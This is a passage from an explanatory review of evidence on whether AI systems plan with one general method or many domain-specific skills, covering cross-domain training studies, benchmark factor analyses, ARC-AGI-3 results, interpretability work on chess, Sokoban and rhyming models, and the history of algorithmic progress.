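One model thus produced 13 specialised programs, as the general-learner view predicts. The results fit less well with the view that models rely on a fixed stock of strategies, because Gemini kept most of its success in domains it didn't recognise, and a remembered strategy doesn't come with a proof for a newly written program. But the results don't show that the models invent their strategies, because people have published good methods for many standard planning domains, and a model trained on those methods needs only to recall and adapt the right one. A stronger test would use newly invented domains with no published shortcuts. GPT-4o's programs succeeded in the two domains that Murray and colleagues invented, but two domains are too few to show how far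 this ability extends.

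## Whether skill carries over between domains in trained models

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved planning problems in eight domains, but Google had trained it on such a wide range of material that its success can't show whether training in one domain helped in another. Researchers can test this by training a model further in a single domain and measuring whether it improves in the others. The single-algorithm view predicts gains in nearly every domain, while the patchwork view predicts them only in domains that share a regularity with the training domain. The general-learner view also predicts that most new skill will stay in its domain, but that the same training method will work in any domain that offers enough practice.

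### Training in one domain and testing in six

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, without using any worked solutions.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a piece of code does without running it). For each domain, they trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 problems, and they tested every copy in all six domains. They repeated the experiment with a larger model and found much the same pattern.

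Qwen improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another domain, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when the problems came from the same domain. The researchers suspect the difference comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Qwen's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice could bring out what it had learned. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped much less on the hardest tests than on the easy ones.

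Results with repeated attempts support this explanation. On a hard mathematics contest, the original 7B model caught up with a version trained on all six domains once both had 64 tries at each problem. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But on zebra puzzles (logic grids with questions such as who owns the zebra), the trained versions solved problems that the original kept missing.

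Another copy trained on all six sets of 3,000 problems together. It did about as well in each domain as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. One network can therefore learn six skills without much interference, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. But the mixed copy had practiced on problems from every domain.

### Better reasoning or better formatting

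Some apparent transfer has little to do with reasoning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The "base" version had only learned to continue text, while the "instruct" version had also learned to follow instructions. One set of training problems was ordinary mathematics. Another was CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every character either always lies or always tells the truth. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

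| Model and training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Knights and Knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no further training | 56.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, mathematics | 76.0 | 60.6 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, CountDown | 67.2 | 29.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, no further training | 69.0 | 72.9 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, mathematics | 72.6 | 65.8 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, CountDown | 72.4 | 70.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 |

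After training on mathematics, the base model's score on zebra puzzles rose from almost nothing to 21.5 per cent, but the instruct model's score fell slightly from 31.5 per cent. The base model had probably been failing to follow the instructions, and almost any practice would have helped with that. The gain on Knights and Knaves is better evidence of transfer because both versions improved.

The programming scores have a similar problem. Mathematics training raised the base model's score on one set of programming exercises from 70 to 82 per cent but lowered it on another from 65 to 39. A change in programming ability is unlikely to explain both results. Li and colleagues found that, after training on code, the base model often answered other kinds of problem in a form that the checking program couldn't read.

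Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. Li and colleagues trained the base model on Knights and Knaves alone, and its MATH500 score rose from 56.4 to 68.4 per cent. The instruct model started at almost exactly that score, so this gain too may come largely from better instruction-following. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a harder test. It trained a 7B model on puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and used no mathematics at either stage. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of very hard mathematics problems that the model solved at least once rose from 16 to 36 per cent.

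Practice on logic puzzles may help with mathematics because the two share particular techniques. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), which used about seven kinds of logic game for training, different games helped different branches of mathematics. An improvement in one general ability would be expected to help in all of them. Puzzles in which letters stand for digits helped with algebra and number theory, and picture puzzles called nonograms helped with geometry. Training on all the games together raised mathematics scores by about 8 per cent on average. Nearly all the gain came on problems of medium difficulty, where systematically eliminating possibilities helps. Easy arithmetic doesn't need this, and the hardest contest problems depend on specialised tricks that the games didn't teach.

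### Practice compared with worked examples

Developers can also train a model to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. This tends to damage other skills more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other domains. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning kept a more even mix of other skills than models trained on worked examples, but gained little outside mathematics.

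In the most recent comparison, how well skill carried over depended heavily on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. They also trained fresh copies of both models on 40,000 worked solutions. Gemma then did worse in every other domain, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and declined on most of the rest. A larger Qwen model had written the solutions, so they were probably closer to Qwen's usual output than to Gemma's.

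One test was BoxNet, a planning problem in which robots move coloured boxes across a grid to matching targets. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, Qwen's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Gemma's success rate per attempt fell. If mathematics practice strengthened a planning method that all capable models share, both should have improved.

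The researchers sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The training was in mathematics, but it also changed how Qwen wrote programs. For one question, Qwen had to write a program that finds where one piece of text occurs close to another. All 16 solutions from before training compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of those from after training used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the range it has to look through.

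Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a set shared by all domains and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked more likely everywhere, including in domains where they don't work. Transfer is positive if the new domain needs the strategies that training rewarded, and negative if it needs the ones that training made rare. The shared set is an assumption, but it accounts for both the gains and the losses. It also lies between the single-algorithm and patchwork views, because a strategy such as binary search is useful in many domains but not all.

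These experiments change only a small part of a model's training, and most of the models are small. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that size alone would produce broad transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics steadily improved the models' performance in mathematics but helped little with programming or science, and it made the larger models in the study worse at zebra puzzles.

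### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Another approach is to leave one domain out of a large model's training and see how much skill the model loses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want the model's release to increase what attackers could do with freely available AI. When it announced the model in October, the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November so that anyone could run and modify the model.

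Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

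The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. The extra training added 57 percentage points with the security material and 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on that material.

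This looks like strong support for the single-algorithm view, which predicts that removing a domain's data does little harm. The extra training could have improved general abilities, such as keeping track of a long task or recovering from mistakes, that help with hacking as well as everything else. There are other explanations, however:

- Writing an attack is a kind of programming. It requires reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a program uses memory and testing ideas, and Moonshot left in the material that teaches these skills.
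- K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had learned about security before the extra training began. Practice in programming may have made that knowledge easier to use.
- Some relevant material may have survived the filter. Ordinary bug reports, for example, often describe the same mistakes that attackers exploit.
- The scores are close to the maximum, which makes the loss look small. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

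The result is therefore good evidence that skill carries over from programming to hacking, a closely related domain, but it doesn't show that skill carries over between distant ones. A more informative version would also remove all programming and measure how much hacking ability a model could regain from a manual. K3's own skills were uneven. The Decoder reported that it scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in independent hacking tests and was also weak in mathematics.

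### Why one factor explains most benchmark scores

Researchers have also applied the statistics behind the *g* factor to AI, calculating how much of the variation in many models' scores across many benchmarks a single common factor can account for. The share is usually larger than the 40 to 50 per cent found in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79 per cent for recent leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It cites an earlier study of 591 models that found 66 per cent.

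As with people's test scores, a common factor doesn't prove a common method. A larger, newer model has usually had more data in every domain, more computing power and more practice than a smaller, older one, so it would do better on most tests even if all its skills were separate.

This effect could be large. Suppose that skill in each of ten domains is separate and depends only on how much training a model has had there. Suppose also that three-quarters of the variation in each score comes from the developer's total budget, which is spread across all the domains, and that the rest is unrelated between domains. Any two scores will then have a correlation of 0.75, and one common factor will explain 77.5 per cent of the variation in the scores. That is about what researchers find, even though no skill transfers between domains in this example.

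Model size seems to be part of the explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three related factors instead of one. The factor that explained the most variation, which the researchers called comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Thomson argued that human test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities, and the same could also be true of AI.

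The remaining variation can matter a great deal for a particular use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a programming test and scores on a difficult test of general knowledge. Few models had scores on both tests, so the figure is uncertain, but a high average score is a poor guarantee of skill in any one domain.

### How long a task models can finish in each domain

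Benchmark percentages are hard to compare across domains because some tests are easier than others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a common scale called the *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine benchmarks. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter would take nearly two years to reach the current level of the others. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software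 doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

Similar growth in many domains is only weak evidence for a single method that keeps improving, because developers were spending more on all these domains at once, which would have a similar effect on separate skills. Tesla's software is a different system from the language models, so its slow progress is little evidence about transfer within a model. The gap in computer use is more informative, because many of the same models took those tests. However, 75 per cent of the failures examined for one benchmark involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and a model could make such errors even if its planning were excellent.

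Newer figures still show large differences between domains. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks, with a plausible range from under two hours to more than 20. It also stated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the same across economically valuable work as a whole.

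### Unfamiliar games

If models learned only a collection of skills in training, they should do badly in domains that were not in their training. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests to check this. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. Ordinary people can solve all the games, and a model's score depends partly on how few actions it takes compared with people.

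The leading models of spring 2026 almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels. The difference between the two scores shows that Astra's success depended heavily on remembering earlier work, as well as on reasoning about the next move.

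In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the guards would move.

This is very close to the general-learner view. Astra used the same abilities to study every game, but it produced special-purpose models and programs. It did this within a single game, whereas AlphaZero needed millions. A fixed stock of skills could hardly have covered rules that the player had to discover, so the result is strong evidence against the simplest patchwork view.

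It is weaker evidence about how Astra acquired those abilities. OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games, so learning the rules of small games could be a well-practised skill. ARC Prize also points out that the games are predictable and have definite endings, unlike much of the real world. Software built around a model can also greatly affect its score. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public set of games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho has a model write and test a working simulation of each game before planning.

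### A general learner with shared parts

The training experiments conflict with strict versions of both views, that one algorithm works in every domain and that there are only special-case methods. Models needed separate practice on logic puzzles and tables, and training on the same mathematics problems improved one model's planning but damaged another's. However, practice on puzzles helped with hard mathematics, and Astra mastered games whose rules it had to discover.

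The general-learner view fits best, except that skills don't stay entirely within their domains, since techniques such as eliminating possibilities or halving a range are useful in many of them. Models therefore transfer skills more widely than people seem to after chess or memory training, though this may be partly because pretraining has already given them relevant knowledge in almost every subject. Practice in one domain can then bring out ability the model already has in another.

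## What trained networks compute inside: search or stored rules

GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games can't show whether it used one general search procedure or many well-practised rules. Researchers can try to find out by examining a network's internal computation. So far they have done this mostly with small networks trained on a single game, and with a few language models.

### How to tell search from stored rules

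A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. A network that uses stored rules chooses an action directly from features of the present situation. In chess, one such rule might be to move a knight to a square where it attacks the king and queen at once. A network that searches works out several possible plans, estimates how each would turn out and picks the best. A network can also do something in between, called *look-ahead*, where it works out later moves along one line of play without comparing alternatives.

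To find out whether a network represents future moves, researchers train a *probe*, a small program that predicts one particular fact from the activations, such as the move after next. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed the answer itself, so researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

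Altering the activations is a stronger test. If a network's choice depends on a planned later move, erasing or replacing that move in the activations should change what the network does now. Researchers can also give a network extra time to compute before it acts. This should help a search, which can examine more possibilities, but not a stored rule that has already produced its answer.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

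Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network alone picks a move in one pass through 15 layers, yet reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because simple rules were unlikely to solve those. In one of them, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move.

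The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for the rook move in the activations for h4. They made a small change to the board so that the winning idea no longer worked, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed version into the original. Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land had a large effect in the middle layers. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent cut was from 50 to 37 per cent.

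They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, greatly reduced the odds the network assigned to the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move from the network's internal activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

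This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did, using 609 puzzles. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other. He also found faint traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth.

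The look-ahead works differently in different positions. The component that carries information backwards matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in other positions. Some components also behave differently when checkmate is near. But Cruz found that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, so it doesn't seem to need a new mechanism for every step.

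Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. In 87 per cent of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers shifted towards safer play. Adjusting one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats led the network to solve 72 per cent of these puzzles, but also to fail some that it had previously solved. Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and learned preferences, and its move depends on which has more influence.

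In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million chess games, using Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without any search program. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. Its success therefore shows that a network can play very strong chess without a separate search program, but not that stored patterns are enough.

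### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test of planning than chess in one respect, because a mistaken push often can't be undone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error. They gave it no rules and no search procedure, but its design let it repeat the same computation several times before each move. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, it solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels. We would expect extra time to help a search, but it could also help other kinds of gradual computation.

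In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look inside a network of the same design. For every square on the board, the probes read whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these readings formed a route for each box. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

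To check that the network was using these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one. The network normally took the short path. They added the probe's code for "never goes here" to squares on the short path, and the code for the correct direction at the start of the long one. This made the network walk the long way in up to 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in up to 80.6 per cent. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 28 and 4 per cent of trials, respectively.

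*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network plans far ahead. A probe predicted its pushes 50 steps before they happened with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. It had apparently learned to do this to get more time to compute. Its plan was usually poor when it began to circle, and improved faster while it circled than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps first removed about three-quarters of the early circling.

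At that stage, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network refined one plan instead of choosing among several. A later study by some of the same researchers gives a more detailed picture. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network keeps separate maps of the board for the four directions, and a high value on a square means that a box there should go that way. It builds and chooses routes as follows:

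1. The network marks the first few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights extend these marks one square at a time, in a straight line if possible and round a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other, and the one with slightly higher values wins.

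This is close to search in the full sense, because the network represents competing routes and selects one. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

This machinery is specific to Sokoban, however. The weights represent moving one square up, down, left or right, and the erasing signals come from walls and boxes. Neither would help with a problem about lifts or chemistry. Guez and colleagues described the learned algorithm as "tailored to the domain". Their design also learned several other grid puzzles and some Atari games, but each required separate training. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but still considered it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

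### Rhymes in language models

A language model covers many domains with one network, so it is a better place to look for a planning method shared across domains. Writing a rhyming couplet is a small planning problem because the second line has to make sense and end with the right sound. A model that didn't plan ahead would write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, writes rhyming lines. The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million *features*, units that each tend to stand for a recognisable concept. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model wrote a second line about a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When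 the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", they could change the last word of the line. The same change at any other point in the text had no effect.

The model therefore represented more than one candidate and selected words that led to one of them. But this plan is very short and has one fixed target. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their copy of the model missed the features. They also chose their published examples from the cases their tools could explain, about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

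Studies of other models suggest that the ability depends on size. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried similar changes on two small open models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters. In one example, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46 per cent, but only when it was added at the last position before the rhyme. Changes at the line break had no effect, which suggests that the model chose the word immediately before writing it, and that hardly counts as planning ahead.

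Ma and Rui compared models from three families at more than ten sizes in *Where's the Plan?*. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when the researchers altered those activations, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 depended on this information. Using probes alone would have made far more of these models appear to plan.

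Little of this evidence bears on whether a language model uses the same machinery to plan different things. Jacopin found that the components that carry the choice of rhyme don't overlap with those most important for recalling facts. That is evidence against one mechanism for everything, but recalling a fact isn't planning, so two planning tasks might still share components. Language models also seem to share some concepts across languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A planner that used these shared concepts could work on a problem described in any language, but the finding doesn't show that such a planner exists.

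### Bags of heuristics

In other tasks, researchers have looked for an algorithm and found a large collection of rules. Addition is one example, even though it has a short, exact procedure that children learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, examines how language models do arithmetic when they have to answer without writing out any steps. Many neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers or the answer. One responded when the answer was between 4 and 6 and made the answer "5" more likely.

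No single pattern of this kind is enough to solve a problem. For 47 + 36, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 3. Together they favour 83 over every other number. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". The finding applies only to what a language model does in a single pass, since it can also write out the school procedure digit by digit.

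Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of discs, provides a similar case. Researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A 2024 study found that the network updates its record of the board with a great many local rules, each for a particular group of squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for capturing a line and apply it everywhere. Earlier probes had shown that the network kept track of the whole board, which had looked like evidence that it had learned the rules of the game.

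The contrast with Sokoban may be partly due to the design of the network. The Sokoban network applies the same weights to every square and runs them several times per move, so one rule for extending a route can serve the whole board. The Othello network and most language models run each layer only once, so they have to learn similar rules separately in different places. The same is true of Leela, in which Jenner and colleagues counted 22 components that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for a bishop and 29 for a rook, spread across 15 layers. A network can therefore contain many similar rules even when the task has a compact solution.

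### Why training might produce a general search

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that training on a wide enough variety of problems should eventually produce a general-purpose search, a process that takes almost any goal and returns a plan for it. He thinks many people reject the idea because they imagine search as proposing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be far too slow.

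People planning a trip to the grocery store start with a simplified problem. They notice that time is their tightest constraint, find a gap in the calendar, choose whichever shop is closest to where they will be, and leave the other details for later. The FF planner also starts with a simplified problem, which shows that a program can generate its own heuristics by a general method. Wentworth adds that heuristics usually depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, someone who is always short of time can start with the calendar when planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout.

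A general search can also call itself to solve subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first search for one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Wentworth expects training to favour this kind of search because training tends to find compact solutions, and one procedure that handles every subproblem takes less space than a separate procedure for each.

This argument leaves out speed. Levin's universal search is also very compact, but it is too slow to be practical. A network has to answer within a fixed number of layers, so training rewards rules that are quick as well as short, and a bag of heuristics may be much quicker. Reasoning models are less limited by this because they can write out as many intermediate steps as they need. The arithmetic and Othello results also show that training doesn't always find a compact solution, even when one exists.

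Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, accepts that people do general search but thinks it is useful only with a rich model of the world and good heuristics. In his example, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe reads the rules and has an hour to prepare. That person can work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable before imagining a single game. Ruthenis regards this ability to plan with newly formed concepts, without practice, as the core of general intelligence. It would waste computation on simple tasks, so small networks would learn specialised rules instead.

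If he is right, we learn little from the absence of general search in Leela or a Sokoban network, because neither would have needed it. GPT-6 Astra's performance in unfamiliar games looks more like the ability he describes. But his claim is hard to refute, since a supporter can say that the networks examined so far were too simple. An opponent in the same online discussion replied that programmers have had general planning algorithms for decades and have gained far more from better concepts and heuristics. Like Hanson, the opponent thought culture could explain the human lead over other animals without an additional algorithm.

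### Many skills in order of usefulness

A third account does not require general search. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills, and that larger or longer-trained networks have more of them. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. Each skill may appear suddenly, but there are so many that average performance improves smoothly.

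Suppose that the second most useful skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A network with the ten most useful skills will then lack the right one about 6 per cent of the time. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6 per cent, and with 1,000 to 0.06 per cent. Failures fall tenfold whenever the number of skills grows tenfold, and researchers see this kind of regular curve when they train larger models. Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect with a network that learned many small, unrelated puzzles, some far more common than others.

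Smooth progress is therefore not evidence for or against a single method that keeps getting better. A general search would itself be a useful skill, so on this account a network should learn it early unless it is much harder to learn than the others. The account also assumes that skills are separate, and language models don't always fit it neatly. Their predictions of many individual words improve gradually, perhaps because those words depend on several skills at once.

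### One domain or many

The chess and Sokoban networks both work out future moves and use them to choose the next one. This rules out the simplest patchwork view, in which a trained network only matches the present situation to a stored response. But none of the experiments found a search that works across domains, which the single-algorithm view requires. Leela's look-ahead depends on components shaped by the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and the Sokoban planner depends on squares and walls. General training methods produced both, as the general-learner view predicts.

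The question remains open for large language models, because the studies of rhyme cover only one task and use models much weaker than those that now rival classical planners. The stronger models also do much of their planning in written reasoning, which a study of a single forward pass would miss. Researchers could test for a shared planner directly by finding the components a model uses to plan in Blocksworld, disabling them, and checking whether it can still plan deliveries. If the model lost both abilities but kept its knowledge of the two domains, that would be the first good evidence of a shared planner inside a network.

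## How progress has come: a few general advances or many special ones

Researchers know a good deal about how problem-solving programs have improved over the decades, though nobody yet knows whether large language models contain a shared planner. The single-algorithm view predicts a few deep insights that helped in every domain, while the patchwork view predicts thousands of small improvements that each helped in one. Both predictions concern the size of an advance as well as the range of problems it helps to solve. A small improvement can help in many domains, so a long series of small improvements doesn't by itself favour the patchwork view.

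### Decades of better algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of progress in satisfiability, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. In most of these areas, better software contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as faster computers. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with perhaps half of the gain due to hardware. Progress was fairly smooth and came mostly in small steps, as Hanson's account of innovation predicts.

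Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress was fast. In satisfiability competitions, for example, solvers got 5 to 15 per cent better each year, but surveys that chose their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) avoids this bias by including every problem that at least one of 57 textbooks treated as important. The result was 113 families of algorithms, such as the methods for sorting a list by comparing items. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with the size of the problem. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half the families barely improved, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because a problem went from exponential to polynomial time. For problems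 with a million items, 30 per cent of the families improved faster than computer hardware.

Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps where Grace had found small steps, partly because the two studies measured different things. A program's speed on real problems depends on many refinements that don't change its worst-case speed, and Sherry and Thompson left these out. They also excluded most methods for special cases, so their survey can't show how much those methods contributed.

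The uneven progress is not strong evidence for the patchwork view. A general insight should improve many families together, but it could not have improved those that already had the best possible algorithm. Some of the biggest jumps also came from the same technique, *dynamic programming*, which solves each part of a problem once and stores the answer for reuse. In 1971 Donald Knuth used it to find the best way to arrange items for quick look-up, a problem that takes exponential time by the obvious method. It also finds the cheapest order for multiplying a chain of matrices. The technique is general, but someone still had to work out how to divide each problem into parts.

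### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software and hardware directly. They took three satisfiability solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best solver in each group solved the following numbers:

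| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Best older solver** | 73 | 93 |
| **Best newer solver** | 106 | 195 |

Compared with the old solver on the old computer, newer software alone solved 33 more problems, newer hardware alone allowed 20 more, and the two together allowed 122 more. Splitting the gain into percentages for software and hardware would not make sense, because each made the other more useful.

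All six solvers were based on *clause learning*. When such a solver runs into a contradiction, it works out which of its choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. The newer solvers' lead therefore came from later refinements, such as simplifying the problem first, deleting unhelpful learned clauses, restarting often and choosing variables more cleverly. None of these is specific to one domain. The test problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, which may have favoured the newer solvers, but the result still shows that many small improvements can add up to a large general one.

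### What made language models more efficient

Sudden progress in neural networks can also have several causes. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15 per cent in the ImageNet picture-recognition contest, while everyone else's was about 25 per cent. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun wrote that the method was his own old network design with "a few tricks". He credited the success to very efficient code for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying variations.

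According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much each change contributed to this fall.

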